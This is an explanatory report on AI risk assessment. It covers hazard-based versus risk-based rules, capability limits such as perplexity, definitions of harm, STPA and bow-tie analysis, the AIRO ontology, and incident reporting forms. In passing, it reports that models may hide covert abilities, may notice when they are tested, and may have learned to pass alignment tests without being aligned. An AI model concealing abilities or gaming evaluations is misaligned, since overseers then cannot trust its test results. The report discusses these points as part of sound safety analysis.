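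This reasoning works because the probabilities of the steps to harm multiply. If a model can barely do the dangerous task, the risk is low whatever the other probabilities are. But a highly capable model may also pose a low risk if few people can misuse it and the safeguards work. Low ability is therefore much better evidence of low risk than high ability is of high risk. Evidence of low ability goes out of date quickly, though, because the next model may be more capable while the safeguards stay the same.

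METR reached a similar verdict on AI that automates research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because the model could not do the work, although it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. By November the models had improved. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because an early warning threshold should be crossed before the risk is high.

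A risk can also change while the capability stays the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes how Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". The company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software meant to catch dangerous requests, but the discovery did not change the models' capabilities in chemistry.

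### The case for and against hazard-based rules

A hazard-based rule applies when a source of harm is present, while a risk-based rule applies when harm is likely or severe enough. EU pesticide law, for example, has a hazard-based rule that bars approval of any substance that authorities classify as a known or presumed human carcinogen, unless human exposure is negligible. A rule that restricted AI models purely for what they can do would work similarly.

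The main argument for such rules is that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Waiting for a reliable estimate could mean acting only after a disaster.

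Unreliable estimates are also easy to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low figures. The developer in the shutdown example could argue that only 1 in 100 groups would succeed, which would lower the total from five a year to one, and no outsider could show that this was wrong. The classifier gap is another reason for caution, because any estimate from those eleven months that assumed working classifiers was too low.

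However, a rule based only on a model's abilities can restrict the wrong model. In the table, a model that lets 1 in 250 criminals succeed and has no filter causes two shutdowns a year. A model that is 100 times as useful to criminals, but has a filter that blocks 99 per cent of them, also causes two. A hazard-based rule might ban the second model and allow the first. The ban would also stop hospitals from using the second model to repair their networks.

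Ability is also hard to measure. According to the commentary on the risk report, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have saturated, so models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic says in its report's limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may notice that they are being tested more often, than it believes. A threshold can also be in the wrong place. METR objected in May that Anthropic's argument about the full automation of research overlooked how much AI could speed up research before that point.

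The best choice depends on whether anyone can count the harm. For the clinic's dose assistant, a regulator can compare five injuries with 200,000 questions, and a ban on every assistant that can state a dose would deprive people of useful information. For a biological attack there is nothing to count, so a threshold on ability is easier to defend, especially if crossing it requires better safeguards instead of an outright ban. Under most company policies, companies already use the hazard to decide when to act and safeguards to reduce the risk.

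### Proposals to limit ability itself

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had suggested industry-wide limits and a way to measure them (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, passing each limit would require proof of sufficient safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

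The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. For a text of *n* words in which the model gave the correct next words the probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives four successive words the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the inverses of those probabilities multiply to 256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. This number is the model's perplexity, and it means the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Real models predict fragments of words, and researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. A lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity that companies agree not to go below.

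Such a limit would apply to a hazard, measured by a proxy. Predicting text well is not dangerous, but models that do it better tend to be more capable at everything else, including dangerous tasks. Perplexity is probably a closer proxy than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

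Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable. He also argued that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

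Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much this matters, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the frontier of open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the frontier gained ten points a year, models at a fixed perplexity would gain about five. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If developers could improve their models only through later training, they would probably put more effort into it than they did in the past.

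Another measure might not solve the problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Every available measure tracks something related to ability, not ability itself. A limit can still be useful if companies choose it cautiously, but equal distances between limits need not correspond to equal increases in danger.

OpenAI's proposal also depends on safeguards as well as ability. Constantin reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The post gives no value for that limit and names nobody to check that companies respect it. The limit also doesn't account for exposure, so a company could stay within it and still raise the risk, for instance by giving the same model a hundred times as many users or connecting it to a power grid.

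## Do the definitions fit gradual and social harms?

Guide 51 counts only damage to health, property or the environment as harm, and its account of probability includes a hazardous event. An attack on a power grid would fit these definitions well, because it happens at a particular time, destroys property and endangers people. Many of the harms that people attribute to AI fit less well. An unfair refusal of a job may damage neither health nor property, and a slow loss of skill does not happen at a particular time. A critic could conclude that safety engineering lacks terms for much of what worries people about AI.

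Factory noise can ruin a worker's hearing over 20 years without anything going wrong on a particular day, and safety specialists still treat it as a hazard and limit how long workers are exposed to it. The narrow definition of harm is a bigger problem than the lack of a single event, because the definitions of hazard and risk both depend on what counts as harm.

### Three difficult cases

The retailer's hiring tool discriminates against a qualified applicant by rejecting them because of a career break. The rejection happens on a specific date, but it probably causes no harm as Guide 51 defines it. The tool's bias is therefore not a hazard either, unless such rejections could also make people ill.

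**A decline in skills.** Suppose the clinic's staff, working without the dose assistant, got 1 dose in 400 wrong when it was introduced and get 1 in 100 wrong after years of relying on it. If the assistant is offline for a day with 800 questions, they now make eight mistakes instead of two. If half the wrong doses injure someone, as before, four patients are hurt instead of one. Guide 51 covers this case by treating the lost skill as a hazard and the injuries as harm. It does not count the loss of skill as a harm in itself, even if a clinician regards it as one.

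**The spread of false information.** A false claim about a medicine can lead a reader to take a harmful dose, which also fits Guide 51's definition of harm. False claims may also make people stop trusting accurate news, but no single article does this, and the damage is not to anyone's body or belongings.

### A hazard as a state of the system

The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, has a definition that fits these cases better. It defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss if it coincides with the worst conditions in the system's surroundings. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method that maps who or what controls each part of a system and looks for ways that control could fail.

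A loss can be anything unacceptable to someone with a stake in the system. Leveson and Thomas list deaths and damaged vehicles, but also lost customer satisfaction and lost sensitive information. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin notes that, on Leveson's view, people specify what counts as a loss. An analyst can therefore count unequal treatment as a loss without first arguing that it resembles an injury.

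The definition also does not require a hazard to be an event. "No clinician on duty can reliably work out a dose unaided" describes a state that could last for years. It is a hazard because an outage would lead to injuries, and the analyst can identify it without knowing how likely an outage is.

On its own, the worst-case clause would include too much, since any aircraft in flight could crash. Leveson and Thomas exclude such cases by requiring a hazard to be a state that people want to prevent. They also exclude the causes of hazards, such as a brake failure or a distracted operator. By this rule, biased training data would be a cause, and the hazard would be a hiring process that rejects qualified people because of career breaks. Some of their other examples, such as two aircraft flying too close together, are more like hazardous situations as defined in Guide 51. Anyone who applied the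 definition to an existing risk list would therefore have to relabel many entries.

### Leaked records and the system boundary

Whether something is a hazard or a harm can depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that designers have some control over. Engineers can control whether a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, but not the wind or the nearest city, which affect how many people die. The release is therefore the hazard, and the deaths are the loss.

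Suppose thieves copy 1,000 patients' records from the clinic and use three of them to empty bank accounts. All 1,000 patients have lost some privacy, and three have also lost money.

| Who is analysing | Loss to prevent | Place of the leaked records |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Patients' privacy | The leak is the loss |
| Clinic | Patients' money | The leak is a hazard, because thieves can use the records |
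| Bank | Customers' money | The records are outside the system, like the wind |

The bank can't recover the records. Its own hazard is that it pays out to anyone who knows a customer's address and date of birth. An entry labeled only "data leak" could therefore be read as 1,000 harms, or as one hazard that led to three harms.

Voice cloning raises the same difficulty. Hutiri and colleagues observe that impersonation harms the person whose voice is copied, but is also often a means to another end, such as swaying an election. They borrow the idea of a "pathway" to harm from environmental risk assessment, where it means the causal chain that must occur before a harm does. Tracing the pathway makes it possible to count the impersonation as both a harm to one person and a step towards harming others.

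### Worse off than what?

To call something damage is to compare it with a situation in which the damage is absent. Abercrombie and colleagues define harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties", without stating what to compare it with. Many philosophers use a counterfactual account, in which an event harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. If *w* stands for how well the person's life goes:

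harm = w(without the event) − w(with the event)

A positive result means that the event harmed the person.

Whether patients were harmed depends on which event one removes. Before the clinic had its assistant, an error rate of 1 in 400 would have meant 500 wrong doses and 250 injuries a year. With the assistant there are five injuries, plus four on the day of the outage, assuming that clinicians still catch as many of its mistakes. Installing the assistant therefore did not harm patients overall, but letting clinicians' skills lapse did, because there are three more injuries than if they had kept practising.

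The counterfactual account has a well-known difficulty that philosophers call pre-emption. Suppose the hiring tool rejects an applicant because of a career break, but a recruiter prejudiced against career breaks would have rejected her if the tool had not. She would have been no better off without the tool, so on this account the tool did not harm her. The recruiter never saw her application, so the recruiter did not harm her either. The account therefore implies that nobody harmed her, even though prejudice kept her from getting the job.

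One response is to compare her situation with how she should have been treated. This gives a more plausible answer, but people then have to agree on what is fair before they can identify a harm. The AI Incident Database uses a test close to the counterfactual one, leaving out harms that would probably have happened without AI. That is reasonable for a database about the harms AI adds, but it would probably exclude this applicant's case.

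Whether a right was violated doesn't depend on this comparison. The retailer can break a law that protects equal treatment even if no one can show which of its rejected applicants would otherwise have been hired.

### Wider definitions of harm

The simplest fix is to extend the list of harms. Abercrombie and colleagues list nine types of harm: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. An annotator can record several harms for one incident, so a discriminatory refusal can count as both "discrimination" and "opportunity loss".

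Perset and Aranda kept the OECD's list short but interpreted it broadly. They count psychological harm as harm to health, and hate speech and false information as breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to an election may come under critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections that way, and under harm to communities elsewhere.

| Case | Guide 51 | Perset and Aranda | Abercrombie and colleagues | Possible hazard under Leveson's definition |
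|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory refusal | Usually no harm | Incident, as a breach of rights | Discrimination; opportunity loss | The process rejects qualified people because of career breaks |
| Decline in skills | Hazard | Probably a hazard until someone is hurt | Over-reliance; loss of critical thinking | Nobody on duty can work out a dose unaided |
| False information | Harm only if it leads to physical damage | Incident if it breaches a right | Information degradation | A tool publishes false claims as fact |

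Wider lists can blur the distinction between a harm and its source. Abercrombie and colleagues class over-reliance as a psychological harm and define it as an excessive belief in a system's accuracy that results in complacency, anxiety or other effects. The belief is the condition that leads to the effects people suffer. Treating false information as a breach of rights is also awkward, since a wrong claim about a medicine can be dangerous without violating anyone's rights.

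Hoffmann and Frase's framework at CSET separates tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible ones, such as unequal treatment. A database can then record discrimination without implying that it is as easy to verify as a broken arm. But a discriminatory hiring decision can cause both kinds of harm, because the rejected applicant loses wages and is treated unequally. Perset and Aranda treat tangibility as one of several dimensions of harm, alongside whether the harm can be counted, reversed or repeated. This works better for mixed cases because each harm from the same decision can be described separately.

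The OECD's phrase "series of events" is the most useful fix for gradual harms. It could cover small incidents that add up, and also individually harmless events that end in an injury, such as years of relying on the assistant. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no such phrase and refers to an incident or malfunction. Even with the phrase, someone has to notice the series. A newspaper may report the injury, but nobody reports a clinician gradually losing the ability to calculate a dose.

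### What happened when people tried hazard analysis

Several research teams have tested whether safety engineers' methods work for social harms. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. The researchers explained STPA and an older method, failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system can fail. They then asked each person how the methods would work on a system they knew.

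The interviewees liked the structure of both methods. They valued STPA for starting with the people affected and what they could lose, but found it hard to decide where a system ends. They also asked how to draw a control diagram for ecological harm, and doubted that either method would work for general-purpose models with no defined use. One said that a concern could be serious even if nobody knew whether it was 10 or 90 per cent likely. This uncertainty is a problem for failure modes and effects analysis, which multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and detection. STPA does not use likelihoods, which avoids the problem but means that it produces a list of hazards without an estimate of risk.

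These were first impressions, since each method got about five minutes of explanation and ten of discussion. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) went further and applied STPA to three systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin controller, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It listed losses including privacy, comfort and autonomy for patients, and creativity and diversity for artists.

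The analysis found hazards that a test of the model alone would miss. The sepsis alert might be accurate enough in an audit and still contribute to a death if a doctor misread it or trusted it too much. Even with no change in the software, the system could in effect control doctors instead of advising them if a hospital required them to follow the alerts.

For the image generators, "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary to show whether anyone could control a hazard. The researchers narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard, where the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish all limit the spread of false content. This makes the problem manageable for one company or artist, but it leaves out the combined effect on public trust of a million images that each look acceptable.

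They also linked the spread of false or harmful content only to losses of quality and reputation. The six losses they listed for this system do not include viewers being misled. The method can include social harms, but only if the analysts think of them. The researchers accept that analysts' values affect the result, but argue that a written list of losses at least lets others see what is missing.

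The most detailed test is *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026), which studied hiring procedures at an international machine manufacturer and a Swiss university school. Human resources staff helped map each procedure, and two analysts then separately searched the maps for anything that could lead to unfair treatment.

| | Manufacturer | University school |
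|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by both analysts | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards found by only one | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 15 | 14 |

An analyst working alone would have missed two or six of the hazards found at the manufacturer, and three or five of those found at the school. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. If the searches were independent and all hazards equally easy to find, the expected total is the product of the two analysts' counts divided by the number they share. For the manufacturer this is 9 × 13 ÷ 7, or about 17, and for the school 9 × 11 ÷ 6, also about 17. Some hazards are harder to find than others, which tends to make the estimate too low, so both analysts probably missed at least two or three in each case.

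Broccia and colleagues adapted the rating scales to social harms. The highest likelihood level, "systemic", is for unfairness built into the rules of a process, which needs no separate event. The lowest impact level, "none", is for differences in treatment that are intentional and justified. For example, the manufacturer's representative argued that asking for an extrovert is fair if the job really requires one. The researchers did not test whether different people would give the same ratings.

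Staff accepted most of the hazards, but with reservations. The school rejected the claim that nobody was responsible for overseeing recruitment, because a named manager already had that job for professorships. The manufacturer agreed that the layout of a CV could influence reviewers, but refused to introduce a standard application form because it considered one too impersonal. The school's staff also said the map left out informal and exceptional appointments, which they called the "messy world around these processes".

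Only three staff members took part, one from the manufacturer and two from the school, and people may be reluctant to call their own procedures unfair. Neither Broccia and colleagues nor the two earlier teams measured whether hazard analysis reduced unfair refusals or other harms.

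## How can a risk entry keep hazard, event and harm apart?

Many of the problems in risk lists start with a single line such as "bias" or "lack of transparency", and splitting that line into separate fields can avoid most of them. The procedure below uses seven fields, in the order in which Guide 51 builds up a risk, although no standard prescribes exactly this form. The right-hand column applies it to the clinic's dose assistant, again assuming that four of the five injuries a year are an afternoon of nausea and the other is a death.

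| Field | What to write | Dose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A thing or condition that could do harm, and that could exist for a year without doing any | The assistant is prone to give wrong doses |
| Exposure | Who or what comes into contact with the source, and how often | Patients, through 200,000 questions a year |
| Event | What happens, with a verb; usually something with a date | The assistant gives a wrong dose (200 times a year) |
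| Harm | One kind of damage, and who suffers it | A patient has an afternoon of nausea |
| Probability | The chance of that harm, per use or per year, with the present controls | 1 in 50,000 per question |
| Severity | How bad that harm is, on a stated scale | Mild |
| Controls | Each measure, and the step it acts on | Clinicians check answers after the event and catch 95 per cent of the wrong ones |

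This entry covers only the nausea. The death needs its own entry, with the same source, exposure and event, a probability of 1 in 200,000 per question, and the highest severity. Adding up the injuries is then safe, because each patient appears once.

A writer who fills in the probability field straight after the event field will tend to record how often the event happens, here 1 in 1,000. Naming the harm before the probability makes it clearer that the figure should be the chance of nausea.

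Some harms don't come from a single event. For hearing loss from factory noise, the writer can put "none" under event and give the daily noise level under exposure. If nobody can estimate the probability, the writer should put "unknown", because a reader might take a blank for an oversight or a zero.

### The bow-tie diagram

Safety managers often draw the same sequence as a bow-tie diagram. Lines from several causes on the left meet at one event in the middle, and lines from that event fan out to its possible outcomes on the right. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, calls the causes "threats", the outcomes "consequences" and the event in the middle the "top event", the moment when people lose control over the hazard. Preventive controls go on the left-hand lines and recovery controls on the right-hand ones. A simple bow-tie for the clinic would contain the following:

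| Threats | Preventive controls | Top event | Recovery controls | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant confuses two drugs with similar names | The screen shows what each drug treats | The assistant gives a wrong dose | A clinician checks the answer | An overdose stops a patient's breathing |
| A monthly update of the drug data never arrives | An alert tells staff that the data are old | | Nurses monitor the patient | Too low a dose lets an infection spread |

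In CAA's *Bowtie elements*, the user first names the hazard and the top event, then the threats and consequences, and then the controls. The last two steps deal with "escalation factors", conditions that make a control less effective. In the clinic, fatigue is an escalation factor because tired clinicians catch fewer wrong answers, and shorter shifts would be a control on it.

"Overreliance" fits sensibly into a bow-tie as an escalation factor, a weakness in the clinicians' checks. Nobody would then count injuries under it separately, as the clinic's mixed register did. *Bow Tie Methodology*, guidance from Australia's defence aviation regulator (DASA), excludes control failures from the causes because they would not lead to the top event on their own. Similarly, a clinician who trusts the assistant too much does no damage while the assistant's answers are right.

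The terms used in a bow-tie do not exactly match those of the entry. The hazard in a bow-tie is often a normal activity. In one CAA example, the hazard is driving a car on a busy motorway, and a tyre blow-out is a threat. In the clinic, the hazard would therefore be using an AI assistant for dose advice, and the specific ways it goes wrong would be threats. "Threat" does not imply an attacker here, and DASA uses "cause" instead.

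Two people can also draw different bow-ties for the same system because they have to choose the top event. CAA's *Creating BowTies* describes the top event as undesirable but recoverable, which would fit both "the assistant gives a wrong dose" and "a patient takes a wrong dose". If the top event is the patient taking the wrong dose, the clinician's check moves from the right of the diagram to the left. Either version works if everyone in the clinic uses the same one. A basic bow-tie has no place for exposure or probability, so it can supplement the written entry but not replace it.

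### An ontology for AI risks

A company with thousands of entries may want software to search and combine them. For this, Golpayegani and colleagues built the AI Risk Ontology, or AIRO. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines classes of things and the relations allowed between them. AIRO has 56 classes and 61 relations, of which about half a dozen classes matter most here:

- A risk source has the same meaning as in ISO 31073. Hazards and threats are two kinds of risk source.
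- A risk is a state of uncertainty about an AI system that could cause harm.
- A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, as it affects objectives.
- An impact is what a consequence does to people, groups, society or the environment.
- A risk control is a measure that detects, reduces or removes any of these.

The relations join the classes in a chain:

risk source → *is risk source for* → risk → *has consequence* → consequence → *has impact* → impact

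Another relation links the impact to the people affected. Golpayegani and colleagues separated consequence from impact to answer the JRC's objection to ISO's AI standards. In the retailer's case, a wrongly rejected application would be a consequence, and the applicant's loss of the job would be an impact.

In AIRO's source file, Golpayegani's *AIRO* (2023), a source, a risk, a consequence or an impact can also have its own likelihood, but only a consequence or an impact can have a severity. A clinic could therefore record separate likelihoods for the wrong answer (1 in 1,000) and the injury (1 in 40,000). The first paper on the ontology, Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis's *AIRO*, matched the ontology's fields to the documentation that the proposed AI Act would require, including each risk's sources, consequences and harmful impacts.

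One of the modelled cases is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same person. The estimate helps to decide whether the victim gets police protection. It relies on a questionnaire that victims answer when they report a crime, and Golpayegani and colleagues note that ambiguous questions or bad timing could make it wrong. Police officers can raise the score, but an external audit found that in most cases they trusted the score despite warning signs. The table sorts this account in simplified form and does not reproduce the published model.

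| Field in the procedure | AIRO class | VioGén |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Risk source | A victim may misunderstand an ambiguous question |
| Exposure | No class of its own; "AI subject" covers who is affected | Victims who report gender violence |
| Event | None; "risk" has to cover it | The system scores a victim's danger too low |
| Harm | Consequence, then impact | The victim gets no protection; the attacker injures the victim again |
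| Probability and severity | Likelihood; severity | Not stated |
| Controls | Risk control | Officers can raise the score |

In a bow-tie diagram, the officers' trust in the score would be an escalation factor, something that weakens a control. AIRO has no class for such factors, so a modeller would have to record the trust as another risk source or attach it to the system in some other way.

### What happens without a class for events

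The missing event class is a bigger gap. Golpayegani and colleagues took ISO 31073's definition of a consequence and replaced "event" with "risk" "for better accuracy", which makes a consequence the outcome of a risk. But a risk is a state of uncertainty, and it is odd to say that such a state has an outcome. Once VioGén has given a victim too low a score, that step is no longer uncertain, and the outcome follows from the score. AIRO's description of the relation avoids this problem by referring to the "materialisation" of a risk, which is itself an event.

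As a result, the risk class holds both the overall uncertainty and the particular thing that might happen. The ontology's documentation, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, lists misuse as a kind of risk but defines it as using a system in a way that does not fit its intended purpose. Misuse in this sense is something people do, and it can happen without hurting anyone.

The clinic would notice the gap when it looked for near misses, because a search for risks without an impact would return both the 195 wrong answers that injured nobody and any possible errors that had never occurred. To separate them, the clinic would have to add its own event class, which the ontology's open licence allows.

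Golpayegani's *AIRO* documents an older version that had an event class but treated risk sources, risks and consequences all as kinds of event. This made a hazard an event too, which is the same confusion as in the OECD's definition of an AI hazard. Dropping the event class corrected that mistake, but it would have been better to keep the class and put it between the source and the consequence.

The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), a companion to AIRO, supplies 402 terms for AIRO's classes. It has 44 risk sources and 20 controls but only four consequences and five impacts, so a company could pick many of its sources from the list but would have to write most of its harms itself. Golpayegani and colleagues did not aim for a complete list and included only the terms they needed for tasks under the AI Act.

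A formal structure does not guarantee clear entries either. Another of their cases is Proctify, an invented tool that watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. Their sample code names one of its risks "inaccuracy risk for darker skin". Software can read that label, but a person still has to work out that the tool may wrongly flag a student with darker skin for cheating.

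### Separate lists for sources and harms

In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogue risk sources and safeguards for general-purpose AI, for people who write standards. They object that the MIT repository's two taxonomies do not cleanly separate cause and effect, because some headings in the Domain Taxonomy, such as "AI system safety, failures and limitations", can also be causes. Sorting the 24 subdomains by unit supports this, since only five were purely harms.

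Their alternative is one taxonomy for harms and another for the dimensions of risk sources. The harms fall into those that come directly from what an AI system produces or does, such as discrimination, and those that come from building and running it, such as pollution from electricity use. A risk source has five dimensions:

- whether someone intends the outcome;
- whether a human, an AI system or both trigger it;
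- whether one part fails or the parts interact badly;
- whether the problem is what the AI can do or what it fails to do;
- whether it emerges before or after release.

These dimensions help in filling in the controls field. If the outcome is intentional, a developer can check customers' identities; if it is an accident, testing and a gradual release are more useful. The interaction dimension covers cases that a list of defects would miss. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", when share prices briefly collapsed partly because of interactions between trading algorithms that were each working as intended. No single algorithm was the source, so an entry would have to name the combination of algorithms.

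The separation is incomplete. The taxonomy of harms includes cyberattacks, fraud and "criminal activities", which are things people do, because the definition of harm that Gipiškis and colleagues adopted begins "a negative event". The catalogue lists "damage to critical infrastructure" as a risk source, although a wrecked power station is already a harm to its owner. Such damage can be both a risk source and a harm, as with the clinic's leaked records, but then the entry should identify whose loss it covers.

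Gipiškis and colleagues offer a scheme but see no obviously best way to sort a long list, and believe that "the completeness of the list is more important than its organization". That view is sound for a checklist, which is what they intend, but less so for a list that a company uses to rank entries or choose safeguards.

### Five mixed entries rewritten

The examples below apply the procedure to five labels that often appear in risk lists. All the cases and figures are invented. The bias example uses the retailer's hiring tool, and the cyberattack example uses the model that helps criminals shut down a company's network.

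| Label | Source | Exposure | Event | Harm and who suffers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | A bank's loan model uses credit records that contain mistakes | 2,000 applicants a year with a mistake in their record | The model refuses an applicant because of the mistake | The applicant goes without a loan they qualified for |
| Deepfakes | Anyone can make convincing fake videos of a film star | Fans whom criminals contact online | A criminal convinces a fan that the star needs money | The fan loses their savings |
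| Job loss | Software can do most of a translation agency's work | 40 translators | The agency dismisses ten of them | A translator loses their income |
| Cyberattacks | A model can find security holes in company software | 10,000 companies use the software; 500 groups a year ask the model for help | A group shuts down a company's network | The company loses a week's production |
| Bias | A hiring tool marks applicants down for career breaks | 1,000 qualified applicants a year with a career break | The tool rejects one of them | The applicant loses a job they would have got |

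The remaining fields depend on the case even more:

| Label | Probability | Severity | Control before the event | Control after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | 1 in 25 per applicant | A home purchase falls through | Correct the records | Appeal to a member of staff |
| Deepfakes | Unknown | High for people with little else to live on | Remove fake accounts | Bank staff question unusual payments |
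| Job loss | 1 in 4 per translator | Depends on how soon they find other work | Retrain staff for other roles | Redundancy pay |
| Cyberattacks | 1 in 2,000 per company a year | A week without production | Filter requests to the model; repair the holes | Restore systems from backups |
| Bias | 1 in 80 per applicant | High for people who urgently need work | Ignore career breaks | A recruiter reviews rejections |

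Labels for AI risks can belong in different fields of a risk entry. "Bias" names a source, "cyberattacks" an event and "job loss" a harm. "Deepfakes" can mean the fake videos or what criminals do with them.

"Lack of transparency" belongs under controls. The bank's model refuses 100 of the 2,000 applicants because of mistakes in their records. It gives no reasons, so few of them know what to dispute, and appeals correct only 20 of the refusals. That leaves 80 applicants wrongly refused, a probability of 1 in 25. If the bank gave reasons and appeals corrected 60 refusals, 40 would remain and the probability would fall to 1 in 50, although the records would contain just as many mistakes.

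The deepfake entry resembles a case in the OECD's article *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, in which a scammer used Brad Pitt's name to deceive a woman. The entry leaves out at least one other harm, the distress and loss of reputation that people may suffer when they appear in fake pornographic images. This harm needs its own entry because a bank's checks on payments do not help these people.

In the job loss entry, the software works as the agency hoped and the dismissals are deliberate, so the source of harm is not a defect. The entry also needs a wider definition of harm than Guide 51's.

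The 1 in 80 probability for bias is the 1 in 4 chance of a wrongful rejection multiplied by the 1 in 20 chance of getting a job. Unequal treatment has a probability of 1 in 4 and needs its own entry. The figure for cyberattacks is five shutdowns a year divided by 10,000 companies.

### The OECD's incident form

A risk register describes what could happen and an incident report describes what already has, but both can use many of the same fields. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset, Aranda and Rispal propose 29 criteria that countries could use for incident reports. They collected 88 candidates from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three systems and added 19 that filled gaps.

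Seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The rest are optional, which keeps reports short. Several things that risk lists often merge have their own fields:

- The link can be a direct cause, a contributing factor, a failure to act, overreliance or misuse, human error, or a failure to comply with the law. Reporters can choose more than one.
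- The type of harm can be physical, psychological, financial and so on.
- Other fields cover the number of deaths or injuries, the groups affected and the action taken.

If the dose assistant made a patient ill, the clinic could tick both "direct cause" and "overreliance", choose physical harm and enter one injury. Overreliance fits well because the example in its description is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool.

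The severity field is the form's weak point. Its options run from hazard and serious hazard to incident, serious incident and disaster, so it combines whether harm occurred with how bad it was or could have been. Splitting it into two fields would fix this fault, which the scale that Perset and Aranda suggested earlier shares. The form also has no field that separates a near miss from a lasting condition, and its closest measure of exposure is the breadth of deployment, from a pilot project to use across many countries.

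Some fields cannot be filled in right away. Sidhu and colleagues note that the number of people harmed may be hard to establish when an incident is reported, and suggest leaving such details to optional or follow-up reports. They also list matching forward-looking risk categories with records of real incidents as an open problem. Using the same words for the event in the risk register and the incident reports would help. If the clinic estimates 200 wrong doses a year in its register and staff report 350, it can see that its estimate was too low.

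### The costs of separate fields

The most obvious drawback is the time required. At five minutes per field, rewriting the MIT repository's 1,725 entries in seven fields would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year for one person. Many headings would also split into several entries, as "deepfakes" did. A general catalogue could reasonably fill in only the source, the event and the harm, and leave the other fields to the companies that use it.

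When a probability is unknown, the writer is under pressure to fill the empty field with an invented number, and a made-up "1 in 10,000" looks as reliable as a measured one. Gipiškis and colleagues consider false negatives, where a developer wrongly concludes it has dealt with a danger, one of the greatest challenges in assessing AI risks. A register full of guesses could make that mistake more likely. Each probability should therefore have its source noted, even if the source is only a guess.

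The fields also suit a single chain of events better than many interacting causes. If an injury needs two causes at once, such as a wrong dose and a misleading label, the writer has to decide whether to combine them. DASA recommends one description where two causes must happen in sequence. That works for two causes, but an entry for the erosion of public trust could have dozens of contributing causes.

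There is little evidence yet that separate fields lead to better decisions. The CAA, a regulator that promotes bow-ties, says that their real strength is that they support meaningful discussions of risk, but this is its opinion. Golpayegani and colleagues analysed 63 works that cite their first paper on AIRO and found that 22 reused the ontology, including a project at IBM, while 36 discussed it as related work. This shows that other researchers find the classes convenient, but not that anyone chose better safeguards because of them. The three cases that Golpayegani and colleagues modelled were illustrations, so they are not evidence of better choices either.

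Until there is such evidence, it makes sense for a company to write complete entries only for problems that could lead it to spend money, change a product or stop using one.
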